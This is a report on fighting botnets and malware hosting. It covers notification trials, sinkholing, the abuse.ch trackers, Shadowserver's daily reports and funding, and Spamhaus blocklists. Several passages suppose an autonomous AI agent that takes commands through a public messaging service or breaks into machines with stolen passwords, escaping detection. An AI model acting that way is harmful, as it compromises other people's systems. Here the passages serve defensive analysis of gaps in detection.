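It is hard to tell how much AbuseHUB contributed to this. The Netherlands already ranked 58th for Conficker in 2011, so it had almost no room to improve, and clean-up began speeding up before AbuseHUB started operating. The clearest gain was in spam, where the Dutch ranking improved from 45th in 2011 to 56th in 2015. But most of that improvement came by 2012, and the researchers' baseline report for AbuseHUB dates from December 2013. Non-members were also a poor control group, because they included hosting companies and mobile networks with very different customers. Van Eeten and colleagues called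 the evidence on faster clean-up inconclusive, but were certain that members now received better data.

Better data helps only if providers act on it. Some Dutch providers had previously warned a customer only after two independent feeds listed that customer. Feeds overlap little, so these providers ignored most of the data.

Çetin and colleagues avoided the problem of comparison groups by running a randomised trial. From November 2017 to April 2018, a European provider with several million customers randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, an email or no notice for 14 days. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved domains and were sent to a page of cleaning instructions if they tried to browse elsewhere. They could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form.

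| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, plus email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email warnings had no measurable effect. Quarantine raised the share of infections cleaned up by only 18 percentage points, because Mirai disappears when a device restarts and most infections ended even when customers got no warning. A provider that credited quarantine for every clean machine would overstate its effect about fivefold.

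The groups were small, and a device can disappear from the data while still infected. To reduce the number of infected devices counted as clean, the researchers watched for another three weeks and treated any customer who reappeared as still infected. Only five of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial had another infection in the next five months.

Coverage was a bigger problem. The researchers' darknet recorded about 150 infected addresses a day on this provider's network. The provider acted only on Shadowserver's feed, which listed about a tenth as many, so most infected customers would have received no warning on a given day.

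*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later trial with 177 customers of a Dutch provider. Of those who received a notice, 92% took at least one of the five recommended steps, such as changing a password or restarting the device, but only 24% took all five. Taking all five raised the probability of a successful clean-up by 32%, and other malware in the home reduced that probability by 54%.

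For funders, quarantine looks like a better investment than more emails, at least for home devices. But quarantine and support staff cost money, and Çetin and colleagues doubt that providers have enough incentive to expand them. *Am I Infected?* (2025) describes an alternative, a website where people can check their own devices without relying on their provider.

### Legal authority and privacy

Anyone can register an unused domain, but taking one away from a criminal requires the cooperation of the registrar or registry, or a court order. The Avalanche operations used both, according to Shadowserver's *Goznym Indictments* (2019). Cooperation avoids the wait for a court, but the company can refuse. A court order generally binds only companies within the court's jurisdiction, so international operations need several orders. In June 2026, Microsoft used American civil court orders, among other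 means, to take over StealC domains in the United States. Shadowserver and the Registrar of Last Resort, a nonprofit that looks after seized domains, worked with police to seize and sinkhole others abroad.

Logging connections is legally easier than changing anything on a victim's machine. The Emotet update ran on computers whose owners hadn't asked for it, and Endgame's first round also included remotely removing the Smokeloader malware from infected machines. Both were police operations, and a nonprofit that did the same on its own authority could be breaking computer-misuse laws.

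Sinkhole logs are sensitive because they list vulnerable machines. Shadowserver gives network owners data only on their own networks, though the responsible national response team and police can receive it too. Privacy concerns can also stop organizations from sharing useful data. Dutch banks knew which customers probably had banking malware, but when van Eeten and colleagues wrote, fears about privacy and bad publicity had kept the banks from giving that data to AbuseHUB. Seized databases are even more sensitive, and the one from StealC contained 9.9 million different logins.

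### Botnets with no domain to seize

Some botnets, including Mozi, have no central controller. Each device infected with Mozi keeps a list of 128 others and hosts its own copy of the malware. In 2023 someone, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, distributed an update that shut Mozi down on the devices it reached. Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, still found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day.

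Defenders can measure such a botnet by requesting its members' lists, as Mohammed and colleagues did, or by joining it. Researchers at Yokohama National University ran machines that posed as members of ZeroAccess, another botnet of this type, and collected the addresses of infected machines from the messages they received. Providers can use these addresses to warn the victims.

Other criminals publish instructions where nobody can remove them. Glupteba, which infected Windows machines, used the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy. If an infected machine lost contact with its control server, it searched for transactions from particular accounts that contained the encrypted domain of a new server. Defenders could decrypt the domain and try to seize it, but they couldn't delete the transaction or stop the operators from posting another. Google disrupted Glupteba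 in December 2021, but it was spreading again by mid-2022.

A botnet that puts its commands directly in the ledger doesn't need a domain of its own. Defenders can read the commands, but the infected machines fetch them through public services that many other people use, so defenders have no botnet domain to redirect to a sinkhole. They would have the same problem with an AI agent that took its instructions through a popular messaging service. The company running the service could see which addresses were connecting, but it would have to tell the agent's addresses apart from those of ordinary users.

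## Checking and sharing malware indicators through abuse.ch

A researcher who finds a server distributing malware can submit the link to abuse.ch, a Swiss project that publishes such finds as feeds and emails the host. One person founded it in 2008, according to abuse.ch (2022), and it now has about 15,000 members. It runs a separate database for each kind of evidence:

| Tracker | What goes in | What comes out | Status in late 2026 |
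|---|---|---|---|
| URLhaus | Links that download malware | Feeds and blocklists; reports to hosts | Active |
| MalwareBazaar | Malware samples | The files, their hashes and the malware's name | Active |
| ThreatFox | Indicators, such as the addresses of controllers | The indicators, with the malware's name and a confidence score | Active |
| YARAify | Suspect files, and rules that describe malware | Matches between the files and the rules | Active |
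| Feodo Tracker | Controllers of five malware families | Lists of IP addresses | Empty |
| SSL Blacklist | Certificates that controllers use to encrypt traffic | Fingerprints of the certificates | Partly active |

One infection can produce entries in three of these databases. URLhaus records the link the victim clicked, MalwareBazaar records the file, and ThreatFox records the controller that the file contacts. In May 2026, for example, abuse.ch's *ThreatFox IOCs* (2026) listed a page on marconiliqhting.com, with a q in place of the g, as a controller for the password stealer Loki, with a confidence score of 100.

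Feodo Tracker covered Dridex, Emotet, TrickBot, QakBot and BazarLoader. Its lists are empty because police operations in 2021 and 2024 left these families with no active controllers, according to abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Anyone who still loads the lists into a firewall gets no protection from them and may not notice. Adolf (2024) pointed out on the mailing list of the firewall project IPFire that the lists had not changed for six weeks. Other botnets are still common. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) counted 14,952 controllers in six months. abuse.ch now refers users to Spamhaus' own list of controllers, which contains between 800 and 2,500 addresses at a time.

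The SSL Blacklist still adds certificates, including one for a program called RatonRAT on 2 July 2026. But its list of controller addresses ended on 3 January 2025, according to a notice in the file quoted in the forum thread *SSLBL Botnet C2 IP Blacklist (IPs only)*. abuse.ch's *Blacklist* page still describes that list as updated every five minutes. The same page offers fingerprints of the way malware opens encrypted connections, with a warning that they may cause many false positives. The project took them from more than 25 million recordings of malware traffic and never tested them on ordinary traffic.

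### What URLhaus accepts

Anyone who logs in can submit a link. Submitters can hide their names from the public but not from abuse.ch, which may ban those who repeatedly break the rules.

abuse.ch's *URLhaus API* sets out those rules. The link must be online and must lead directly to a payload, meaning a file that harms or infects a computer when someone downloads and runs it. URLhaus refuses:

- links that are already dead
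- link shorteners and other redirects that don't host the file themselves
- phishing pages, including sites that host phishing kits
- adware, because users usually have to accept a licence before it installs
- exploit kits (web pages that attack a visitor's browser), unless the link serves the final malware

The rule on redirects keeps the database tidy, but it leaves out companies that could also help, such as link shorteners, which can stop victims from reaching the file by disabling one link. Some redirects seem to get in anyway. A link that an anonymous user submitted in August 2026 has the tag "redir-302", after a code web servers use for redirects.

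### From submission to "offline"

On 9 January 2026 at 16:35 UTC, URLhaus added several links on the domain netrip.ddns.net. They led to versions of Mirai for different processors, because Mirai infects many kinds of device.

URLhaus tries to download the file behind each link and records its hash, type and, if possible, the name of the malware. Some criminals serve the file only to visitors from one country. If the submitter tags the link with that country, URLhaus tries the download from an address there.

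The link also goes into the feeds, most of which URLhaus regenerates every five minutes. The feeds that block whole domains have stricter criteria than the list of links. They include a domain only if it is serving malware or was added to the database in the past 48 hours. They also leave out the million most popular websites, because otherwise one malicious file on GitHub could cut subscribers off from all of GitHub.

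URLhaus then looks up the network's abuse contact in a database from the company Abusix and emails a report. Hosts can also download a free feed of the links on their own network, and abuse.ch recommends doing so every 15 minutes.

After that, URLhaus keeps testing the link and marks it "offline" when it stops serving a payload. abuse.ch's *URLhaus ASN CSV Feed* (2026) already listed the Mirai links as offline at 18:23 the same day, less than two hours after they were added to the database. Other links stay online longer, such as two files on the file-sharing site catbox.moe that were still online more than four days after URLhaus listed them in November 2025.

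URLhaus lists a takedown time for each dead link. Spamhaus's documentation for programmers defines this as the time the hosting provider took to remove the site. But URLhaus can detect only that the link has stopped serving the file, not who removed it.

URLhaus began sending abuse reports to hosts in June 2018, and many bounced. *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (abuse.ch, 2018) lists the reasons. Some abuse mailboxes were full or didn't exist, and some hosts' spam filters rejected reports for containing a malicious link. Other hosts accepted email only from customers or required a web form, which rules out automatic reports. GoDaddy and DreamHost replied under a new subject line without including the original report, so abuse.ch's founder couldn't tell which report they meant.

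### Correcting errors

In August 2026 Spamhaus added lists of withdrawn entries for three of the databases, so that subscribers can delete those entries from their own systems. Spamhaus' *Changelog* warns that a withdrawal from URLhaus doesn't mean the link was harmless. The entry may have been a mistake or may have expired, and the list doesn't show which. An outsider therefore can't use the list to calculate how often URLhaus is wrong.

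MalwareBazaar records false positives separately, and they make up most of its withdrawals. The first batch contained over 1,700 samples, only about 0.2% of the 830,000 that members had shared by late 2024. However, abuse.ch can withdraw only the mistakes that someone notices.

abuse.ch can also withdraw an entry by mistake. If it restores the entry, it removes it from the list of withdrawals without an announcement. Spamhaus advises subscribers to download the full data again from time to time, because those who collect only the newest entries would miss the restored one.

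### How quickly hosts reacted

In 2018 the founder measured how long sites stayed online after URLhaus reported them. The average over 38,924 reports was 3 days, 2 hours and 33 minutes. Of the more than 600 hosts that received reports, 104 reacted within six hours on average and 13 within one hour.

The ranking of the fastest hosts means little. At least 12 of the 13 had five or fewer sites go offline, and Clouvider's first-place time of 19 minutes was based on a single site. The averages also left out every site that was still online. The 59-minute average for Hurricane Electric, an American network, covered only two of its seven sites because the other five were still up.

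By January 2019, malware sites were staying online for an average of 8 days and 10 hours, according to abuse.ch (2019). The earlier figures came from about two months of measurement, which was too short to include the slowest removals, because a site's time online enters the average only when the site goes offline. The longer average therefore does not necessarily mean that hosts had become slower.

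A network's average reaction time can be misleading. The Italian network CriticalCase, for example, had 151 active malware links in both October 2018 and January 2019, and its average reaction time was 21 hours and 58 minutes on both dates. The same links had probably been online throughout without affecting the average.

There is no current average to compare with these. abuse.ch's *Statistics* page for URLhaus contains only a notice that the figures are unavailable. A researcher with access to the database could calculate an average from the takedown times of individual links, but would need to include the links that are still online. Testing the links independently would also be safer. Bayer and colleagues built a system that did this for several blocklists, checking each link 12 times, first as soon as it was listed and eventually at weekly intervals.

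### What the takedown totals count

By 11 November 2024, members had shared 3.2 million malware sites. abuse.ch (2024) reported that 3.18 million had been taken down and that the project had issued 4.12 million takedown notices. URLhaus has since grown to more than 3.8 million links.

The first two figures imply that 99% of the sites were taken down. Abuse desks that let reports bounce probably didn't achieve that, so the total probably includes sites that went offline for other reasons. Criminals delete files when a campaign ends or move them to another server. Owners find the break-in themselves or hear about it from a different notifier. An infected router may restart or get a new address from its provider. A site could also only appear offline, because a criminal who recognises URLhaus's requests could block them and keep serving the file to victims.

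abuse.ch's *URLhaus Database* (2026) lists 11 malware links on the domain de-25x800.com, all of them offline. The domain still pointed to Cloudflare, so somebody had removed the files or blocked access to them without disabling the domain. The record doesn't show whether this was the criminal, the site's owner, Cloudflare or the host behind it.

Some sites are gone before a notice could have had any effect. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domains that criminals register, found that some links from blocklists were already dead when first checked. Showing that notices cause removals would require comparing reported sites with similar unreported ones. Without that comparison, funders can't treat the 3.18 million takedowns as a measure of the project's effect, though they can treat the 4.12 million notices as a measure of its work.

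### Who runs it and who pays

For its first 12 years, abuse.ch was one man's hobby. In abuse.ch's *Moving Forward* (2020), the founder, whom the project calls only Roman, described running about 50 servers and 200 sandboxes, mainly in his spare time. He had asked for money from large organisations that used the data, but none made a substantial commitment.

A public appeal did better, attracting more than 20 sponsors, and in April 2021 the project moved to the Bern University of Applied Sciences. But Roman still did all the work, and he needed more money to hire one or two people. In August 2022 Spamhaus Technology, which sells Spamhaus' data, became the main licensee of abuse.ch's data too. A Swiss company, abuse.ch AG, operates the databases.

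Spamhaus had put thousands of working hours and hundreds of thousands of dollars into the project by July 2025, according to abuse.ch (2025), but there were still regular outages and Roman still had a day job.

Abuse.ch complained in *Community First* (2024) that much of the strain came from a small number of heavy users, most of whom contributed nothing. The project made logging in compulsory from 30 June 2025 so that it could limit them. The change also caused trouble for ordinary users of security products. In *Abuse.ch API key required but no option in integration*, a customer of the software company Elastic reported that Elastic's abuse.ch connection had no field for the new access key.

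abuse.ch's *Terms of Use* (2025), which the project last updated in October 2026, allow free use for non-profit purposes, up to a limit. Companies may have to pay for URLhaus, MalwareBazaar and ThreatFox. A company that contributes data can get free access, but only after it has paid for six months and passed a review. The other three databases are free for everyone. Nobody may use the data to train an AI model without written consent from Spamhaus, so a host that wanted to build its own malware detector this way would have to ask first.

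Paying customers also get faster correction of false positives. A wrong listing usually hurts the website's owner most, and the owner has no other reason to buy the data.

Under the partnership, Spamhaus adds data from URLhaus, MalwareBazaar and ThreatFox to its own lists. If a server appears on both a Spamhaus list and an abuse.ch feed, both listings may come from a single submission, in which case they are no stronger evidence than one listing.

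### Dependence on contributors

The 15,000 members probably include many who only download data. In URLhaus's first ten months, 265 people together submitted an average of 300 links a day.

Some people now contribute far more than that. In July 2026 abuse.ch introduced a leaderboard and badges for contributors, and its *about the community hub* describes a badge for more than 100,000 submissions. For comparison, 100,000 submissions would equal almost 2% of the 5.3 million items that members had shared by late 2024. If a few such people lost interest, URLhaus would find fewer malware sites, and criminals could appear to have become less active.

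The badges reward volume. One badge, for 50,000 links "taken down via URLhaus", also credits contributors for sites that may have disappeared on their own. The submission rules limit the damage, since contributors who flood the database with dead or harmless links risk a ban. But contributors who want to climb the leaderboard still have more reason to submit thousands of similar Mirai links than to spend a week on one unusual server.

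### What the definition of malware leaves out

URLhaus defines malware by what a file does to the computer that runs it. This suits a project whose members can download and test files, and it keeps disputes about legality or offensive content out of the database. But it excludes a lot of harmful activity. Thieves can use a fake bank page to empty somebody's account without installing anything, and abuse.ch sends people who find such a page to Netcraft and other anti-phishing services.

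An autonomous AI agent could also fall outside the definition. If its operator installs it on a rented server and it breaks into other machines with stolen passwords, there may be no malicious file to download. The program could be an ordinary software package that thousands of people use for legitimate work, in which case URLhaus would have nothing to list.

ThreatFox accepts a wider range of evidence, but each record still needs a threat type, such as botnet controller or malware delivery, and the name of the malware. An AI agent that controlled infected machines could get an entry on those grounds. The entry would help a host find the server, but the host might never learn that an agent was running it.

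## Delivering reports to network owners: the Shadowserver Foundation

abuse.ch emails a host about individual malware links. Shadowserver instead gathers what its scans, honeypots, sinkholes and sandboxes found on a network in the past day, and sends it to the network's owner each morning free of charge. Shadowserver's *Network Reporting* puts the number of vetted subscribers at more than 10,000. They include 201 national CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams), which cover 175 countries and territories. Smaller counts still circulate because the service has grown, from about 4,600 network owners in March 2020 to 9,000 organisations at the end of 2024.

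### How a network owner subscribes

To request reports, an organisation fills in a form listing its contacts and networks, either by ASN or as blocks of addresses. An organisation that owns a domain but rents its servers can ask for reports on the domain instead. It will get fewer types of report, because Shadowserver can filter only some of them by domain, such as the one on hacked websites. A national CSIRT can ask for data on its whole country, and a registry for data on its top-level domain.

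Staff then validate the networks and verify the contacts, emailing the applicant if they have questions. This check keeps impostors from using the reports to choose targets. Staff normally process all waiting applications at least once a month, so a host that signs up in the middle of an incident may get its first report too late. Shadowserver doesn't explain on its sign-up page how it verifies control. It could start with the public records of the regional internet registries, but these would rarely help someone who rents a single server.

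After that, Shadowserver matches events to subscribers automatically. It processes three to four billion events a day. Every morning it sorts the previous day's events (in UTC) by address into files for the subscribers responsible for those addresses. The same event can go to both the host and the national CSIRT.

Matching by country is less exact, because an address has no fixed location. Shadowserver (2025) used two methods to calculate the share of each continent's IPv4 addresses held by direct subscribers. The first assigns an address to the location of the network that announces it, and the second uses a geolocation database to estimate where the address is in use.

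| Region | End of 2021, by network | End of 2024, by network | End of 2024, by geolocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7% | 44% | 77% |
| Asia | 15% | 29% | 36% |
| Europe | 50% | 63% | 60% |
| North America | 53% | 59% | 67% |
| South America | 6% | 33% | 52% |
| Oceania | 40% | 65% | 61% |
| World | 36% | 49% | 57% |

Direct subscribers hold about half of the world's addresses. Because the shares count addresses rather than organisations, a few large telephone companies can greatly change a continent's figure. South America's rose from 11% to 33% in 2024.

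Owners of the other half may still get the data through their national CSIRT. Tens of thousands of network owners do, for example through the Early Warning programme of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In 2020, Shadowserver said it reached over 90% of the internet when national CSIRTs were included. But the data only helps a host if the CSIRT passes it on, and some CSIRTs lack the staff or software to do so. Shadowserver (2026) describes a package of free tools, "Shadowserver-in-a-Box", that lets a CSIRT process the files and alert the affected networks automatically.

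Direct subscribers also miss some of the data. In March 2026 police and companies disrupted Tycoon 2FA, a service that helped criminals steal logins protected by a second authentication step. Shadowserver sent its list of the service's domains only to national CSIRTs, so a hosting company with a direct subscription would have had to get it from its CSIRT.

### Vulnerable, hacked and malicious machines

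The reports are spreadsheet files, which subscribers receive by email or download through a programming interface. Each row describes one event and typically contains a timestamp, the IP address and port, the network's ASN, a severity level and a tag for the problem. The remaining columns depend on the report. For example, a row about an exposed device can contain its maker and model.

There are 145 types of report, and most of them list services that anyone on the internet can reach, such as databases, printers and remote desktops. Shadowserver calls its warnings about exposed and vulnerable machines an early warning service, and its warnings about compromised machines a victim notification service. For a host deciding what to do, it helps to divide them further:

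| What the row describes | Example | What the host can conclude | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed service | A database that answers strangers | Possibly a mistake, possibly intended | Tell the customer |
| Vulnerable software | A mail server running an old version | Attackers could break in, or already have | Tell the customer and set a deadline |
| Compromised machine | A hacked website, or a machine that contacted a sinkhole | The customer is probably a victim | Help with the repair, and isolate the machine if it harms others |
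| Attacking machine | Password guessing against a honeypot | Hacked, or rented for attacks | Investigate, and suspend if it continues |
| Criminal infrastructure | A controller, or a link that serves malware | Possibly rented for crime | Verify, then remove |

The last two rows are the most likely to lead to takedowns. A host might also suspend a hacked website that is infecting visitors, but it has little reason to remove a server just because its software is out of date, and many hosts' terms wouldn't allow it.

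Staff have to read each report's description carefully, because similar reports can require opposite responses. When Shadowserver's honeypots detect an order to flood a victim with traffic, Shadowserver sends one report to the network hosting the controller and another to the network of the intended victim. Both reports contain IP addresses and concern the same attack, so a host that confused them could suspend the victim's server, taking it offline as the attacker intended.

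A separate report lists machines that took part in such floods, according to the networks or victims that observed them. Shadowserver warns that attackers may have forged some of these source addresses. Others belong to badly configured servers that attackers bounced traffic off, and these servers need to be reconfigured rather than taken down.

### Working through one day's report

Suppose a hosting company in Amsterdam opens its files on a Tuesday morning in July. They cover Monday and contain 304 rows.

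The company first sorts by severity, which Shadowserver has assigned to every event since October 2023. This puts 300 rows about routers and cameras at the bottom. They come from Shadowserver's *Device Identification Report*, which has the lowest severity level, INFO, and doesn't indicate whether the devices are vulnerable. The company can use these rows to update its inventory, or stop receiving them.

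The four remaining rows describe:

- a mail server running a vulnerable version of Microsoft Exchange, rated CRITICAL
- a virtual server that guessed passwords on a honeypot at 23:30 UTC
- a server that responded like a controller for Cobalt Strike, the attack tool
- a customer's hacked online shop

Severity alone is a poor guide to which of these to handle first. The Exchange server may be its owner's most urgent problem, but nobody has yet seen it harm anyone. The company should look at the suspected controller and the password guesser at the same time, whatever their ratings, because other people's machines are at risk.

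Next it identifies the customers. The timestamps are in UTC, and Amsterdam is two hours ahead in summer, so the password guessing happened at 01:30 on Tuesday local time. An employee who read 23:30 as local time would look up who had the address two hours before the guessing. If customers rent servers by the hour, that could be someone else.

For the Exchange server, an email with a deadline is probably enough. Shadowserver bases most assessments in its *Vulnerable Exchange Server Report* on the version number, so a server that the customer has protected in some other way may still be listed. Installing the update may also not be enough, because attackers who got in beforehand may still have access. In its *Vulnerable HTTP Report*, another CRITICAL report, Shadowserver strongly recommends checking any listed system for signs of a break-in because attackers are already exploiting many of the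 flaws it covers.

The company can check the password guesser against its own traffic records. If the server contacted thousands of other machines on the same port, the honeypot row was correct, and the company can suspend the server or cut off its outgoing traffic while it contacts the customer. The suspected controller needs more care because authorised testers use Cobalt Strike too. The company would be justified in removing it if the account were new and used a stolen credit card and the customer didn't reply, but not if the customer were a security firm with a written contract for the test. The shop's owner probably needs help to clean the site and fix the vulnerability that let the attacker in.

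Wednesday's report covers all of Tuesday, so a server that the customer repaired on Tuesday afternoon can still appear in it because of a scan that morning. Thursday's report is a better test of the repair because it is the first to cover only the time afterward.

Even then, a missing row can mean different things. Shadowserver repeats its service scans every day, so if the Exchange server disappears, the customer has probably updated it, switched it off or put it behind a firewall. The password guesser appears only if it happens to contact a honeypot, so its absence for one day proves very little. Subscribers can also ask for a "delta mode" that reduces the volume of the reports. If this mode leaves out repeated findings, they can't treat a missing row as proof of repair.

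### The 2020 funding crisis

For more than 15 years, the network equipment maker Cisco was Shadowserver's main funder. By early 2020, Shadowserver kept 1,340 servers in a California data centre that Cisco provided. The servers stored about 12 petabytes of data and ran the scans, sandboxes, sinkholes and daily reports. A sponsor also paid seven of Shadowserver's American staff. The European Commission, national CSIRTs and banks funded a separate European nonprofit, which mainly supported police investigations.

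Shadowserver knew that it depended too heavily on Cisco. According to *Read First*, its public appeal of 16 March 2020, it was preparing to announce an alliance of many sponsors, with Cisco's support. But at the end of February, Cisco told Shadowserver that it could no longer be the primary funder. Four of the seven donated staff left immediately. The other three would leave on 26 May, and Shadowserver had to move its servers out by the same date.

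Shadowserver had no reserves to pay for this. It needed $400,000 for the new data centre and the move, and donors had to commit that money by 31 March and pay it by 15 May. Running the American operation for the rest of the year would cost at least another $1.7 million, bringing the total to at least $2.1 million.

Without the money, Shadowserver would have stopped most of its other core services along with all of its daily reports, which tell national CSIRTs and network owners about infected machines on their networks. Shadowserver warned that millions of machines could lose the protection of its sinkholes. Its European work could have continued at first, but it too relied on the American data centre.

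Cisco declined to explain its decision to Krebs on Security (2020), a news site about computer crime, but said it supported the change to an alliance and would consider taking part. Richard Perlotto, a director of Shadowserver, said that many national CSIRTs had no money and that Shadowserver had never charged them because Cisco paid the bill. He also thought working quietly had made fundraising harder, since few people knew what Shadowserver did.

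Help came quickly. Shadowserver's *New Data Center Requirements* (2020) recounts that Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, offered the $400,000 for the move within 24 hours of the appeal. In April Cisco extended the deadline to 31 August because of the pandemic, and in May Shadowserver signed contracts for a new data centre. The other large donors were:

| Donor | Amount | Period |
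|---|---|---|
| HDR Global Trading, operator of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX | $400,000 | Four years |
| Trend Micro, a security company | $600,000 | Three years |
| Internet Society, a nonprofit | $400,000 | Not stated |
| Avast, a security company | $500,000 | 2020 |

The Block's *BitMEX operator commits $400K to cybersecurity nonprofit Shadowserver* reported the first of these gifts, and Shadowserver's *Fundraising Update* (2020) announced Trend Micro's. Shadowserver moved in August and planned to interrupt all reports from the 14th to the 18th. On 8 September, it announced that Avast's gift had brought it to the $2.1 million target.

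With Newmark's gift, the large donations add up to $2.3 million, but some of that was for later years. If HDR paid in equal instalments, about $1.6 million was for 2020, and smaller donors would have had to give roughly another $500,000.

The rescue also depended on luck. Newmark's offer removed the most urgent problem in a day, and Shadowserver got three more months to solve the rest because of the pandemic. A CSIRT that relied on the free reports for its national warning system could have lost its main source of data with ten weeks' public notice.

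### Who pays now

Shadowserver's operating costs were at least $5 million a year in early 2025, and less than 1% of its roughly 9,000 subscribers, or fewer than 90 organisations, contributed. If all subscribers had split $5 million equally, each would have paid about $560 a year.

Charging everyone would in theory solve the funding problem, but some of the least protected networks would probably drop out, and their hacked machines would continue to attack others. Perlotto also objected on principle in 2020, saying that Shadowserver would never sell data on victims because nobody should have to pay to find out that they are one. Since 2020, Shadowserver has offered voluntary invoices, which help organisations that want to contribute but find it hard to make a donation.

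In October 2022, Shadowserver started the alliance it had been planning before the crisis. The alliance's first partners included Mastercard, Akamai, Avast, Trend Micro and Newmark's foundation, and Newmark gave another $500,000 in March 2023, according to Shadowserver.

The British government has become an especially important funder of Shadowserver. In early 2021 its foreign ministry funded a short project to find more subscribers in Africa and the Indo-Pacific, and it later paid for Shadowserver's public dashboard. In February 2024 Britain promised £1 million, about a quarter of Shadowserver's annual costs. It later included that money in a larger commitment, which covered core services until March 2025 and projects in Africa and the Indo-Pacific until March 2027.

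The subscription figures suggest that this money helped. The share of African addresses covered rose from 7% at the end of 2021 to 41% two years later, while North America's rose only from 53% to 57%. Africa, where Shadowserver paid people to recruit subscribers, had by far the largest increase of any region, though some African networks might have joined anyway.

Shadowserver's newer projects include work with essential public services in Central and Eastern Europe, supported by Google's charity, Google.org. In November 2026 it joined a pool of organisations that NATO can use to help partner countries with security.

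The concentration of funding is hard to judge because the announcements don't give the size of the larger British commitment, but Britain may have replaced Cisco as the sponsor whose withdrawal would harm Shadowserver most. The money for regional projects pays for training and recruitment, and those projects would have little to offer without the scanners and the data centre. A prospective funder should therefore ask who has paid for the core services since March 2025, and how many months they could run if the largest sponsor withdrew.

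### Whether the reports speed up repairs

Shadowserver can tell a host about a malicious server but cannot make it act, and it does not penalize hosts that delete its reports. A host that deliberately shelters criminals could even subscribe and use the reports to warn its customers, though Shadowserver's vetting may keep some such hosts out.

Shadowserver measures progress by counting vulnerable and compromised machines in each country and publishing the totals on its dashboard. A falling total doesn't show that the reports caused the fall, because software makers also install updates automatically, owners throw old devices away, and news coverage of serious flaws reaches people who have never heard of Shadowserver. Comparing subscribers with everyone else would also be misleading, because organisations that sign up for free security reports probably look after their machines better to begin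 with.

Shadowserver has unusually good data for a fair test of whether its reports speed up repairs. It scans networks whether or not they subscribe, so it can measure how long each one takes to repair a flaw. Researchers could compare networks that joined in January with similar ones that joined in December, and check whether the early group became faster in the months between. The test would be better if Shadowserver chose at random which applicants in its monthly queue to enrol first. The differences might be small, but the test would cost very little and would give funders far more information than the number of reports sent.

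In the quarantine trial by Çetin and colleagues, the provider's email warnings made no measurable difference. This suggests that a report has little effect unless the network owner does more than forward it, although a company that rents a server may pay more attention to such emails than a home user does.

### 15,579 infected websites and nobody to tell

Other researchers find abuse but have no comparable way to deliver their findings. *We Know 15,579 Websites Are Infected. How Do We Tell Them?* (Helme, 2026) describes websites that Helme's company, Report URI, found running malicious scripts. Some stole card details on payment pages. Others tricked visitors into installing malware, sent them to fake login pages or attacked certain versions of iOS.

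Helme counted only sites that were still infected and that his team had no doubt about, but thousands more were suspicious. He estimated that the confirmed sites received more than 135 million visits a month, about 8,700 each on average, though some were among the most popular sites in France, Spain or Germany. Report URI sells this kind of data and so benefits from publicity about the problem, but Helme calls the traffic estimate very conservative.

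His team was finding infected sites much faster than it could report them. It had no contact details for the owners, because they weren't customers. Few sites had a security.txt file, a standard place to publish a contact for security problems. The team wrote to the sites where an infection would do the most harm, but the vast majority of its messages went unanswered. Helme asked readers for ideas and offered national CSIRTs lists of the infected sites in their regions, hoping they would have more success.

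The number of sites isn't the obstacle to delivering Helme's list. In June 2026, in an operation against the SocGholish malware, police obtained login details for about 1.4 million hacked WordPress sites, 90 times as many as on his list. Shadowserver could distribute the data as a special report because it already had thousands of verified contacts and a system that sorts findings by network. It also accepts data from partners for its regular report on hacked websites, so a partnership would be an obvious way to deliver Helme's list as well.

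That would get the list to hosts and CSIRTs, but not necessarily to the people who can repair the sites. A host would still have to find the customer behind each domain and persuade them to act, and customers may ignore their host just as they ignored Helme. But the host, unlike Helme, can suspend a site whose owner doesn't respond.

Some of the infections could perhaps be stopped without contacting thousands of site owners. Helme explains that some sites were infected because they load a script from another company that attackers have hacked. Others load scripts from expired domains, which a group he calls DeadTag buys and uses to serve malware. If a registrar suspends one of those domains, the malicious script stops loading on every site that uses it. Helme doesn't say how many sites were infected each way, but sorting the list by script source would show which few companies to contact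 first.

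## Pressing hosts to act: Spamhaus blocklists

Hosts are under more pressure to respond to Spamhaus than to Shadowserver's daily reports, which they can delete without consequence. Other companies refuse mail, and sometimes all traffic, from the addresses on Spamhaus's blocklists. If a listing also covers a host's innocent customers, their mail bounces and they complain to the host.

### How a listing takes effect

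A mail server that uses the Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) looks up the IP address of each machine that tries to deliver a message. If the address is listed, the server can refuse the message before receiving it. Spamhaus rebuilds the SBL every five minutes and answers lookups from more than 80 servers, according to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*. Spamhaus also claims that its data protects billions of mailboxes. In 2018 Word to the Wise, a blog about email delivery, published a bounce message showing that Microsoft had refused mail because of a Spamhaus listing.

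A listing can also hurt customers who send their mail through another company. Some filters check the SBL for the IP addresses of websites that a message links to, and SpamAssassin, a popular free filter, can also check for those sites' name servers. If a host's name servers are on the SBL, a message that links to any of its customers' sites may end up in the spam folder.

Spamhaus' main lists work differently:

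| List | What it contains | Main use | How an entry comes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus Blocklist (SBL) | 30,000 to 40,000 entries, each an address or a range | Refusing or filtering mail | The host or network asks, after fixing the problem |
| Botnet Controller List (BCL) | Single addresses of servers that criminals use only as controllers | Blocking all traffic at routers and firewalls | Through Spamhaus' online checker |
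| DROP and ASN-DROP | Address ranges and whole networks under criminal control | Blocking all traffic, especially on large networks | Ranges leave with their SBL entry; networks apply through the checker |
| Domain Blocklist (DBL) | Domains with a poor reputation | Filtering mail by its sender and links | Through the checker |

The BCL cuts the connection between a controller and its victims. If a company's router uses the list, an infected computer inside the company can't send stolen passwords to the controller or receive new commands. DROP, short for "Don't Route Or Peer", does the same for whole ranges of addresses. Rollernet, a small network, announced in its *Spamhaus Don't Route Or Peer (DROP) List* that it would neither send traffic to those ranges nor accept traffic from them.

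### Getting on and off the lists

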